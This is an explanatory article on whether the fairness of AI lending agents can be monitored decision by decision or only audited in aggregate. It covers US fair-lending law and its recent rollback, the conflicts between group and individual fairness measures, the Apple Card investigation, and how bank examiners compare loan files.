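# Can the fairness of AI decisions be monitored live, or only audited in aggregate?

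## What is being asked, and why look to lending for an answer?

Fairness monitoring means checking whether an automated system treats people differently because of race, sex or another legally protected characteristic. Lenders, employers and public agencies now leave part of their decisions to AI systems. Some of these systems are agents, programs that gather information and act on it over several steps without a person directing each step. Most checks happen after the decisions are made and cover thousands of them together. More recently, researchers have been trying to check for fairness while the system runs.

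A woman applies online for a $15,000 loan to buy a used car. An AI agent reviews her application, credit file and bank statements and denies the loan, giving unstable income as the reason. Before the denial letter goes out, a second program has a moment to let the decision through or hold it back. It has to judge whether the denial was fair using her file, the agent's stated reason and a log of earlier decisions, probably without any record of her race.

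Her file alone will seldom show whether the decision was fair. Her income may really be unstable. But the agent may also have approved a man last week whose deposits were just as irregular, and nobody could know that without opening his file. Or the agent may count every gap between paychecks as instability, in a region where one ethnic group does most of the seasonal work. Somebody would have to compare many files to find that out.

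An aggregate audit tests a set of decisions after they have been made. A live monitor is a program that checks decisions as the system makes them and can raise an alarm or hold a decision back. An auditor who finds a problem next spring can get the lender to change the agent, and a regulator may be able to make the lender compensate the people it wronged, but by then the woman who wants the car will have borrowed elsewhere on worse terms or gone without. A live monitor could send her file to a loan officer the same afternoon. But if most of its alarms are false, it will waste loan officers' time, and they will soon stop reading the alarms.

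A denied applicant can do little herself. A US lender must notify her of the denial and keep its records, and recent changes in the law left both duties in place. But the notice covers only her own application, and the lender holds the records needed for any comparison with other applicants that would show discrimination.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. The main list of these characteristics for credit in the United States is in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Congress passed the act in 1974 to ban discrimination by sex or marital status, and in 1976 added race, color, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer-credit rights. Regulation B contains the federal rules that implement the act.

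Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. Sometimes one sentence is enough to show it, as when a lender learns that someone is retired and says "don't bother applying". Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's guide to the current text, cites this example from the regulation's official commentary. Disparate treatment can also go unstated, as when an agent marks an application down because of a Spanish surname and the denial letter gives some other reason.

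A neutral rule has a disparate impact when it burdens one protected group more than others without sufficient justification. American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* recounts a case against Luther Burbank Savings, a California bank that had a $400,000 minimum for a type of large mortgage. The Justice Department claimed that the minimum had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic borrowers because they received too few of the loans. The case ended in a consent order in 2012.

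Suppose that bank had run a live monitor. When the software refused a request for $250,000, the monitor would check the refusal against the bank's policy and find that they agreed. It would find the same for a white applicant who asked for $250,000, and no two decisions would be inconsistent with each other. The disparity appears only in the totals, and even those leave out people who saw the minimum and never applied.

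The legal test always involved more than a gap between groups, though. The old commentary on Regulation B, reprinted in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that opposes the recent changes, made an exception for a practice that met a legitimate business need, unless the lender could reasonably meet that need as well by means with a less disparate impact. An auditor can address the first part of that test by computing approval rates, but needs information about the business to determine whether a $400,000 floor served any need and whether a $200,000 floor would have served it too.

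### Why lending is the test case

Anyone who checks an AI agent for discrimination is reviewing someone else's decisions from the outside, as bank examiners have done for decades. Examiners review files that loan officers closed months earlier and try to work out whether a similar borrower from another group would have got the loan. They often don't know the applicants' race, because outside mortgage lending the rules mostly keep lenders from asking. The live monitor in the car-loan case is in much the same position but has far less time.

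Lending is also better documented than most decisions about people. The application is a document, the answer is usually yes or no, and the lender has to keep the file. A recruiter who passes over two hundred résumés may record no reasons.

US credit law has also addressed both individual decisions and patterns of decisions from early on. The Senate report on the 1976 act left courts and agencies free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices as well as its "motives or conduct in individual transactions". In 1991 Congress told the agencies to refer a case to the Justice Department when they believed a creditor had shown a pattern or practice of unlawful denials. So regulators have spent fifty years trying to connect what happened to one applicant with what happened to thousands, and their successes and failures are on record.

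The comparison with lending is imperfect because AI decisions are easier to check in one way and harder in another. An engineer can rerun a software agent on an altered copy of a file, while a loan officer can't judge the same file afresh. But a lender can replace the model behind an agent overnight, whereas a bank's staff and habits change slowly enough for an examiner to catch up with them.

### What US law forbids now

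Older accounts of fair lending describe a federal regime that the government largely dismantled in 2025 and 2026. This matters for monitoring because it changed what a statistical gap can prove.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, acted first. In its bulletin *Fair Lending* (July 14, 2025), it announced that its examiners would no longer examine for disparate impact. They also stopped asking for a bank's own analysis of its disparate-impact risk. The bulletin followed an April 2025 executive order in which President Trump directed agencies to drop the doctrine as far as possible.

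The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which has been responsible for Regulation B since 2011, then changed the regulation. It received about 64,500 comments on its proposal and adopted it unchanged, publishing the final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), on April 22, 2026. Since July 21, 2026, Regulation B has provided that ECOA contains no "effects test", the older name for disparate impact.

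The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under some anti-discrimination statutes, and in each it has looked for language about effects. The CFPB argues that ECOA has no such language, and points out that the Federal Reserve Board relied only on the legislative history when it wrote the effects test into Regulation B in 1977. NCLC replies that ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" listed characteristics. It finds the same phrase in the job-discrimination law that the Supreme Court read to cover effects in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and says Congress had *Griggs* in mind. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, but Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said in 2024 that every district and appellate court to face the question had accepted them.

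The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has some authority over lenders, chiefly in car finance. In August 2026 it announced that it would bring no more disparate-impact claims, and it loosened three earlier settlements with car-dealership businesses. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, argued that liability without evidence of intent pushes companies into making race-based decisions to avoid it. This constitutional objection is also a practical one for anyone building a monitor. A program that tracks approval rates by race has to know or guess each applicant's race, and a lender that responds to an alarm by approving more people from one group because of their race risks disparate-treatment claims from applicants in other groups.

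Disparate treatment remains illegal under ECOA and a concern for all three agencies. Using a neutral-looking criterion as a proxy, or stand-in, for a protected characteristic is also illegal, but only if someone designed or applied it "with the intention" of advantaging or disadvantaging people on that ground. That test is awkward to apply to a machine-learning model. A model that learns from repayment data may rely heavily on a zip code that tracks race, even though nobody at the lender wanted it to. Under the new text, this appears not to violate ECOA. The answer is less clear if the lender's own monitor detects the pattern and the lender leaves the model running.

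The OCC no longer treats disparate impact as a ground of liability, but its staff still analyze mortgage data for signs of disparate treatment. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) confuses the ground with the method when it describes disparate impact as "statistical analyses for identifying discriminatory lending practices". Before the change, a gap between groups that the lender could not justify might itself have been the violation. Now it is a reason to look for particular people whom the lender treated worse than similar applicants. This makes comparing similar applicants more important, and that comparison is closer to what a live monitor might do than a yearly table of approval rates is.

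#### The rule in court

Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rule, which stays in force while they proceed. Two nonprofits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, filed the first in Washington on May 27, 2026, with two companies, BLDS and SolasAI. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026), BLDS supplies statistical analysis to banks and government bodies, and SolasAI develops software.

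The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, according to a later post by Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), and the judge's schedule for written arguments runs to January 12, 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor predicts an appeal whoever wins, and thinks the Supreme Court may well find that ECOA has no disparate-impact liability. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, which NCLC announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

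#### Where disparate impact survives

The doctrine has a separate legal basis for home loans. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, home-equity loans and home-improvement loans. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to remove its disparate-impact regulations, which have been its framework for such cases since 2013, but it cannot overturn the Court's reading of the statute. None of this helps the woman with the car loan, because the Fair Housing Act does not cover car loans.

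She would have to rely on state law. California, New Jersey and New York all keep disparate impact in theirs. Illinois went further on July 31, 2026, when its governor signed a law that extends the doctrine to loans and credit cards from January 1, 2027, according to Orrick's *Illinois expands state disparate-impact liability to lending and credit decisions* (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor's *Illinois enacts disparate impact standard for credit decisions* (2026) explains that in a credit case under that law the lender has to prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed, whereas in an employment case the complainant has to prove that one did. Lenders in Illinois therefore have a strong reason to keep measuring group disparities and to record the alternatives they tried, whatever happens to Regulation B.

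California's legislature addressed the examinations as well as the doctrine. *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement* (Place, 2026) reported that by early September 2026 the legislature had passed AB 801, the California Fair Lending Examination Act, and sent it to Governor Gavin Newsom for signature. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes a requirement that the state's financial regulator examine the books and records of banks, credit unions and residential mortgage lenders at least once every four years.

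Federal agencies are also moving away from disparate impact in hiring and public benefits. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which governs employment, so no agency can repeal it there. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old disparate impact guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the same act, which covers federally funded programs, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

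### Duties to audit and duties to monitor

A few laws require someone to check for discrimination, and most of them set a schedule for the checks. Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic category, then divides each rate by the highest one. If a tool advances 30 percent of Black applicants and 40 percent of white applicants, and no group has a higher rate, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.75. The employer must publish a summary of the results, but the law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

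Colorado's AI act of 2024 would have required companies to review their high-risk systems for discrimination at least once a year. The legislature postponed the act in 2025 and replaced it in 2026 with a narrower law that relies on notices and explanations to the people affected.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring continuing checks. It classes as high-risk most systems that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants or judge eligibility for public benefits. The company that supplies such a system must collect and analyze data on its performance throughout its use, and the organization that uses it must monitor its operation and report risks to the supplier. Amendments in 2026 moved the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. A lender could probably meet its duties by regularly reviewing the system's logs. The act does not require it to test each denial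 for fairness before notifying the applicant.

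## Is unfairness a property of one decision, a pair of decisions or many?

A lender could test each denial for some kinds of unfairness before it notifies the applicant, because all the evidence is in that applicant's file. Other kinds consist of a difference between files, so a monitor that checks one file at a time will miss them no matter how accurate it is.

Bank examiners already sort evidence in roughly this way. The *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, a manual shared by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and four other federal agencies, describes three methods of proving discrimination in lending. The simplest is overt evidence, which shows that a lender openly uses a protected characteristic, so the examiner doesn't need to compare one applicant's file with another's. One example is a credit card with a limit of $750 for applicants aged 21 to 30 and $1,500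 for older ones.

Comparative evidence requires at least two files. In the manual's example, a lender found a court judgment on the credit report of a non-minority couple who wanted a car loan. It discussed the report with them, learned that the judgment no longer stood, and made the loan. When it found adverse information about a minority couple, it denied them without asking them about it. The second couple's denial looks routine unless the examiner compares it with the first couple's file. The examiner doesn't have to prove prejudice, but the lender has to give a credible explanation for the difference.

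Showing disparate impact requires many decisions, as with the California bank's minimum loan size. In August 2025 the FDIC removed disparate impact from its manual chapter, *Fair Lending Laws and Regulations* (2025). It kept overt and comparative evidence, and a passage on using statistics to find out whether a protected characteristic influenced a bank's decisions.

Machine-learning researchers have defined another kind of unfairness, which can only be detected if later outcomes are also known. For example, checking whether a lender wrongly rejects more good payers from one group than from another requires knowing which applicants were good payers.

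| What someone must observe | Unfairness it can establish | Example | What a live monitor could see in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | Stated or recorded use of a protected characteristic | An agent's log gives public-assistance income as the reason for a denial | All the evidence, if the log records the real reason |
| A pair of decisions | Like cases treated differently | Two applicants have equally irregular deposits and only one gets the loan | All the evidence, if it can find or construct the second case |
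| Many decisions | Unequal approval rates | The lender approves 80 percent of one group and 40 percent of another | A running tally |
| Many decisions and their outcomes | Unequal error rates | The lender denies more of the good payers in one group | Nothing until borrowers have had time to repay or default |

The second and third rows differ in whether they give one person evidence of unfair treatment. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) argue that any failure to treat an individual fairly should produce finite evidence, meaning a limited set of cases that someone can point to. A denied applicant could take a pair of files to a lender or a court, but a gap in rates doesn't show that she should have got a loan.

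### Rates and the single decision

Group fairness measures are equations between rates. Let G be an applicant's group and S the system's score. D = 1 means the applicant is approved, and Y = 1 means the applicant repays or would have repaid. P(D = 1 | G = 1) is the probability that a member of group 1 is approved.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal approval rates:

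P(D = 1 | G = 1) = P(D = 1 | G = 2)

Equalized odds requires equal approval rates among people who would repay (y = 1), and separately among people who would not (y = 0):

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = 1) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = 2)

Calibration requires that a given score s go with the same chance of repayment in both groups:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = 1) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = 2)

None of these can be true or false of one decision. Suppose the woman who was refused the car loan is the first woman in the lender's log. The approval rate for women is 0 percent, and it rises to 50 percent if the agent approves the next woman. Neither figure is much evidence of how the agent treats women.

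Her denial could appear in either of two longer logs. In one, the agent approved 6 of 10 women and 6 of 10 men. In the other, it approved 3 of 10 women and 6 of 10 men. Her file, the stated reason and the letter are the same in both, and only the other decisions differ. In the second log, the agent would have had to approve three of the seven women it denied to match the men's rate, but the rates don't show which three.

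### Why a monitor has to choose a measure

The measures also conflict with one another. For example, a lender might score applicants as high or low and approve only the high scorers. In both groups, 90 percent of high scorers and 40 percent of low scorers would repay.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| High scorers, all approved | 80 | 40 |
| Low scorers, all denied | 20 | 60 |
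| Applicants who would repay | 80 | 60 |
| Approved among those who would repay | 72 of 80 (90 percent) | 36 of 60 (60 percent) |
| Approved among those who would default | 8 of 20 (40 percent) | 4 of 40 (10 percent) |

The score is perfectly calibrated, since it means the same thing in both groups. But the approval rates are 80 and 40 percent, so demographic parity fails. Equalized odds also fails, because a good payer has a 40 percent chance of being wrongly denied in group 2 and a 10 percent chance in group 1.

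Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this kind of conflict is almost unavoidable. They considered three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, people who turn out to be positive cases (here, good payers) should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who turn out to be negative cases. The last two conditions resemble equalized odds, but compare average scores instead of decisions. A scoring system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have the same base rate (here, the same share of good payers). Even nearly meeting all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

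Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a similar result from a public dispute about COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that among Black defendants who did not reoffend, the share rated high-risk was nearly twice that among white defendants. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Chouldechova showed that both findings could hold together, and linked them in one equation:

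FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends, and PPV is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high-risk, and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom it rates low-risk. If two groups have the same PPV but different p, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR. In the data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, p was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. For example, if PPV were 60 percent and FNR 30 percent in both groups, the equation would give an FPR of about 49 percent for Black defendants and about 30 percent for white defendants.

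Whether a monitor raises an alarm therefore depends on the choice of measure as well as on the lender's conduct. In the lending example, a monitor that checked calibration would raise no alarm, while one that checked demographic parity would report a 40-point gap in the same decisions. The lender also can't simply fix whatever sets off the alarm. To approve 90 percent of good payers in group 2, it would have to lend to about 45 of that group's low scorers. Repayment on the group's loans would fall from 90 percent to about 64 percent, and low scorers in group 1 could ask why people with the same score got loans when they did not. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their theorem also covers human decision-makers, so returning to loan officers would not remove the conflict.

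A live monitor is likely to use demographic parity because it is the only one of the three measures that needs no repayment data, and a lender usually never learns whether the people it denied would have repaid. But demographic parity ignores ability to repay, which a lender may lawfully consider. A lender can reduce this problem by computing the measure among people who share other characteristics, an option Chouldechova mentions for all these criteria. For example, it could compare approval rates for men and women with similar incomes and credit records. This is still a group measure, but it depends on deciding which applicants are similar.

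### The distance between two people

Individual fairness starts from a single decision. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues proposed it in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) because equal rates across groups can hide bad treatment. A lender hostile to a minority group could approve the same share of applicants from every group, but choose the minority group's weakest applicants, turn away its strongest, and later cite the defaults as a reason to stop lending to the group. They mention a milder version in hiring, where firms under audit interview enough minority candidates but take less care to pick the best ones.

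Their condition applies to every pair of people x and y:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

M(x) is the set of probabilities that the system assigns to the possible outcomes for person x, D is the distance between two people's sets of probabilities, and d is the distance between the two people in the respects that matter for the task. For a loan that the lender either grants or refuses, D can be the difference between two approval probabilities. Fleisher (2021), in *What’s Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives an example with two college applicants from the same school who have similar grades and test scores. The distance d between them is 0.01. The system gives one a 0.9 chance of admission and the other, whose family is less wealthy, a 0.7 chance. D is therefore 0.2, far more than 0.01, so the system violates the condition.

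The condition applies to the chance of each decision, but a log usually records only the decision made. If a lender always approves a credit score of 660 and always denies 659, two nearly identical applicants have approval chances of 1 and 0, the largest possible difference. A hard cutoff like this breaks the condition for people just on either side of it. The lender could comply by raising the chance of approval gradually with the score and drawing lots in the middle range, but applicants might well find that less fair than a cutoff.

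Treating like people alike doesn't guarantee equal rates either. Dwork and colleagues showed that the largest gap in approval rates this condition allows is the smallest average distance that one group's members would have to move for the group as a whole to match the other. In the example above, 40 of the 100 people in group 2 would have to move from low to high. If people with the same score are at distance 0 and high and low scorers are 0.5 apart, the largest permitted gap is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percentage points. If high and low scorers are 1 apart, the permitted gap is 40 points and the lender's actual policy passes.

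So the verdict depends on d, and the inequality doesn't specify how to choose it. The woman with the car loan might earn $42,000 a year, mostly between May and October, while a man earns the same amount in equal monthly deposits. Suppose the agent gives her a 40 percent chance of approval and him 85 percent. If d includes monthly swings in income, the two may be 0.6 apart, and the difference in treatment is acceptable. If d includes only yearly income and past repayment, they may be 0.05 apart, and the agent has treated her unfairly. A survey, *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), suggests education and job experience as features for comparing job applicants, but someone still has to decide whether three years spent caring for a parent make a candidate less experienced.

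Dwork and colleagues admitted that justifying the metric, as they call d, was among the hardest parts of their proposal. They wanted it to be public, and expected a regulator to impose it or a civil-rights organization to propose it. Scoring every pair is also a lot of work, since ten thousand applicants make almost 50 million pairs. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) explores asking a panel of experts to score a small sample of pairs, but no sample can guarantee fairness for all of them, and the pair that matters to a particular applicant may be one that nobody scored.

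### Objections to individual fairness

Fleisher denies that treating similar people similarly is enough for fairness. A college that rejects everyone treats similar applicants similarly, yet the capable ones have a complaint. A defender of individual fairness could say the complaint is about justice or some other value, but Fleisher thinks "unfair" is the right word for it. The objection is a problem for individual fairness as a definition, but it matters less for a monitor meant to find discrimination, since a lender that rejects everyone isn't singling out a protected group.

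Fleisher's worry about where the metric comes from is more serious for a monitor. Some researchers want to learn the metric from people's judgments of which applicants are alike. Averaging over many judges removes random mistakes but preserves any bias that most of them share. If loan officers generally distrust seasonal work, a monitor trained on their judgments will place seasonal workers far from everyone else and let the agent's denials through. He recommends checking group rates as well, because a bias nobody noticed in the metric may still appear in those rates.

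Fleisher also argues that individual fairness presupposes the moral judgments it seems to provide. He imagines a university whose system prefers white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back, making race a good predictor of success. Another university adds points to Black applicants' test scores to make up for unequal access to test preparation. For each system, one can write a metric under which it treats similar people similarly, so the definition does not distinguish between them. A possible reply is that the metric d is still useful as a record of moral judgments people have already made, since software can apply it consistently to thousands of cases. Fleisher finds this promising for tasks where a coherent metric exists.

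Fleisher thinks that for some tasks no set of distances can correctly represent how similar people are. An admissions committee can't decide between Bridget, who volunteers for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Their grades are equal and both scored 1300 on the SAT. Claire retakes the test and scores 1320, and the committee, reasonably, still can't decide. If being undecided means that two candidates are equally far from the ideal applicant, Bridget is as far from it as Claire was before the retest and as far as Claire is now. But Claire is now closer than she was, so no set of distances can satisfy all these conditions. Fleisher suggests that a ranking which allows ties might replace the distances, though it would no longer show how far apart people are. The problem is probably milder in lending, where the decision depends mainly on the chance of repayment.

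### Is the conflict with group fairness real?

An employer adjusts its hiring software so that women get interviews at the same rate as men. A man then loses his interview and points to women with very similar qualifications who kept theirs. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that this apparent clash between group and individual fairness is a disagreement about why the groups differ.

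Binns gives the example of a bank whose records show that men repay more reliably than women. The bank may conclude that the gap is unjust, perhaps because clerks gave men more time to pay. It could then apply a group measure by requiring equal approval rates, or an individual measure by adjusting women's repayment records before comparing them with men's. Or the bank may conclude that the gap reflects personal choices. Calibration is then the natural group measure, and comparing unadjusted records is the natural individual one. Each view of the cause therefore supports both a group measure and an individual measure, so the conflict is between the two views, not the two kinds of measure. Binns adds that individual fairness is a fine-grained kind of group treatment, because everyone with the same recorded features gets the same answer.

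This argument is persuasive as philosophy, but the bank still has the hard task of estimating how much of the gap came from lenient clerks, and it can't determine this from a log of decisions. Binns concedes that agreeing on such assumptions is difficult, and that computing approval rates is easier than finding a defensible similarity metric.

US law also bars most lenders from using one of his options. Raising a woman's score because she is a woman would ordinarily be disparate treatment. Lenders have some room to design special-purpose credit programs for underserved groups, but the 2026 changes to Regulation B attached new prohibitions and conditions to them, as Cooley notes. A monitor that checks ordinary loans will therefore usually compare the records as they stand, which in practice means treating the recorded differences as legitimate even if nobody at the lender believes they are.

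### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his new Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a community property state. A co-founder of Apple replied that he too had received much better terms than his wife. The regulator that investigated did not name either man, but the blog Pixel Envy identifies them as David Heinemeier Hansson and Steve Wozniak. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card and set the limits, reviewed both couples' files again and within days raised the wives' limits to match their husbands'.

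The Apple Card complaints were about pairs of decisions, but the New York State Department of Financial Services answered them mostly by studying a large set. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes a review of several thousand pages of records, interviews with complainants, and a statistical study of nearly 400,000 New York applicants who applied between the card's launch in August 2019 and the first complaints. The department used regression, which estimates how one factor relates to an outcome while holding other factors fixed. It found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, with no evidence of disparate treatment or unlawful disparate impact.

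The department published the conclusion but not the gap between men's and women's limits before the adjustment for credit history, the gap afterwards, or the margin of error. The report also doesn't explain how the analysts identified which applicants were women.

Even a fully published regression might not have settled the original complaints. Suppose, for illustration, that 150,000 of the applicants were women and the system had wrongly cut the limits of 200 of them by $10,000 each. The average limit for women would have dropped by about $13, which a regression could easily miss. The tweets were weak evidence too. Many couples among the hundreds of thousands of applicants must have had unequal limits, and those in which the wife got the higher limit had less reason to complain of sex discrimination.

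The department asked Goldman Sachs to explain its decisions about each person who had sent the department a complaint, and each time the bank pointed to lawful factors such as credit score, debt, income or missed payments. Spouses who shared their money often had different credit records, for instance because only one of them was named on the mortgage. But the report doesn't specifically explain the twentyfold gap, or why the bank raised the two wives' limits if their credit records had justified the lower ones. The bank may have found a mistake or wanted the bad publicity to stop.

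In Dwork's terms, the couples and the bank used different metrics. The couples thought that two people who share a household's income and assets are alike. Goldman Sachs compared each person's own borrowing history, and the New York State Department of Financial Services did something similar in its regression, which matched people on credit characteristics. A wife whose husband alone signed the mortgage is close to him on the couples' metric but may be far from him on the bank's. The department acknowledged that credit histories can carry past discrimination into present scores, but it treated those histories as a lawful basis for lending.

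The wives had little explanation or recourse in the meantime. The law required the bank to give reasons when it denied credit, but not when it approved a card with a low limit, and the bank had been making new cardholders wait six months before asking for a higher one. A live monitor that compared spouses' applications could have flagged a twentyfold difference for a human reviewer before either spouse saw an offer. The reviewer might have raised the wife's limit that day, as the bank did once the complaints were public, without knowing whether her sex had affected the original limit.

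## How do bank examiners test for discrimination, and where have their tests failed?

Federal bank examiners rely more on comparing files, and less on regression, than New York's regulator did in the Apple Card case. They use a bank's overall figures to decide where to look, then compare denied applications with approved ones to see whether the bank treated anyone worse than a similar applicant from another group. If there are too many files to read, agency statisticians run a regression.

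In 2009, five agencies set out this procedure in the manual that the FDIC shares with other regulators, and the OCC includes it in its own handbook. When the OCC dropped disparate impact, it kept the handbook's tests for disparate treatment.

### Choosing what to test

Examiners can't check every kind of loan a bank makes, so they begin by screening. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires most mortgage lenders to report each applicant's race, ethnicity and sex, which lets regulators compare lenders before anyone visits a bank. *Fair Lending* (2009), a Government Accountability Office report, describes one such screen. Each year the Federal Reserve matched loans to minority borrowers with the same lender's loans to non-Hispanic white borrowers, using income, loan amount, location, date and a few other facts. It then listed the lenders whose remaining price gaps were statistically significant.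 It flagged 260 of 8,886 lenders in the 2006 data.

The OCC's annual screening covers only mortgages. For other loans, including car loans, its examiners start from a general assessment of the bank's risks, and they may have to guess applicants' race from names and addresses.

Examiners next choose what the manual calls a focal point, a combination of a loan product, a market or office, a period, and two groups to compare. For example, they might compare Hispanic applicants who were denied home-improvement loans at a bank's Phoenix office last year with white applicants who were approved. A wide gap in denial rates is one reason to choose a focal point, especially if the gap remains among applicants with similar incomes. Other warning signs are vague lending criteria, frequent exceptions to the rules, and loan officers whose pay depends on how many loans they make.

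If the bank denied fewer than five applicants from the protected group in a year, or approved fewer than 20 from the comparison group, examiners normally choose something else to examine. They can make an exception for a stark pattern. The manual's example is a bank that approved almost all of 100 applicants from the comparison group and denied all four from the protected group. Without a pattern like that, examiners may never test how a small bank treats a group with two or three denials a year.

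### Reading the marginal files

The number of files to read depends on how many the bank has. The agencies give the ranges in the *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures Appendix* (2009):

| Files | Number in the past year | Fewest to read | Most to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials, protected group | 5 to 50 | All | 50 |
| | 51 to 150 | 51 | 100 |
| | More than 150 | 75 | 150 |
| Approvals, comparison group | 20 to 50 | 20 | Five times the denials read, up to 50 |
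| | 51 to 250 | 51 | Five times the denials read, up to 125 |
| | More than 250 | 100 | Five times the denials read, up to 300 |

Suppose a bank denied 120 Black applicants and approved 900 white ones. If the examiners choose to read 60 of the denials, they read between 100 and 300 of the approvals. They can read fewer files at a bank with a strong compliance program.

Examiners pick the files most likely to be marginal, meaning that the applicant was neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified, and add random files only if they run short. They then set aside denials of clearly unqualified applicants and approvals of clearly qualified ones. Marginal denials include those of applicants who just missed a requirement or seemed to meet every requirement. They also include denials based on a judgment another person might reasonably have made differently, such as whether to believe an explanation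 for a break in employment. The denial of the woman who wanted the car loan would probably count, since another underwriter might have seen ordinary seasonal work in her deposits.

The agencies give two reasons for concentrating on marginal applicants. A loan officer has more discretion when the case is close, so bias has more room to affect the decision. Marginal applicants also depend more on the lender's help. An applicant whose debt payments take 50 percent of his income may look hopeless at a bank with a 36 percent limit, but he may have savings that could pay off a car loan and bring him under the limit. Whether he gets the mortgage then depends on whether somebody at the bank suggests paying off the car loan.

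Sampling this way helps examiners find mistreated applicants, but they can't use it to estimate how many there are. If they find three suspicious denials among 60 files, they can't conclude that 5 percent of the bank's denials were discriminatory, because they chose the files by looking for suspicious ones.

For each reason for denial, the examiner ranks the denied applicants from the protected group by how close they came to the bank's standard. The one who came closest is the benchmark. The examiner then looks for "overlaps", which are approved applicants from the comparison group who were no better qualified than the benchmark on that point. The examiner also compares each overlap with the denied applicants further down the ranking.

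Ranking applicants is harder when the bank has helped some of them. In the manual's example, a bank lowered one applicant's ratio of debt payments to income to 42 percent by counting short-term overtime pay, and approved him. It denied a woman from a protected group whose ratio was 46 percent, without counting overtime pay that would have lowered it to 41 percent. The examiner uses 41 percent for her, which makes the man an overlap. A program that compared only the ratios in the files would have found that the bank denied the weaker applicant.

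The OCC warns that one file may show only that the bank followed its own criteria. Examiners review files to find differences in how the bank applied those criteria, not to judge whether a particular loan was a good idea. They must treat any clear instance of such a difference as a potential violation, "even if the comparison consists of only two files".

### The bank's explanation and the referral

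When examiners find an overlap, they ask the bank to explain it in writing. The *Appendix* lists common answers and ways to check them. If the bank says its staff didn't know the applicant's race, it has to show that they couldn't have known. Examiners assume the staff knew if anyone met the applicant or if the surname is easily recognizable as Hispanic. If the bank says it made an exception for a loyal customer, examiners ask whether loyal customers from the protected group got exceptions too.

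Some explanations are harder to test. A bank can say that both applications were close calls and that two underwriters reasonably decided them differently. Examiners reject this explanation for identical applicants but may accept it for applicants with different strengths and weaknesses, unless other files show that the bank counts those strengths selectively. A bank may also lawfully lend to an unqualified relative of an important customer while denying a similar applicant from a protected group who has no such connection.

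The bank can also argue that it was inconsistent with everyone. It has to show that similar applicants from the protected group received the same favors about as often and to about the same degree. If it does, the examiners find no violation. So a pair of files that looks like discrimination may reflect general inconsistency, and examiners can tell only by reading more files. The same problem arises with an AI agent that gives different answers when it reads the same application twice.

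The reason also has to be the one the bank used at the time. The OCC tells examiners not to clear a denial because of a weakness they spot in the applicant's credit unless the bank based the denial on it. This standard is hard for a live monitor to meet, because the monitor might easily find a lawful reason in almost any denied file and let the denial through.

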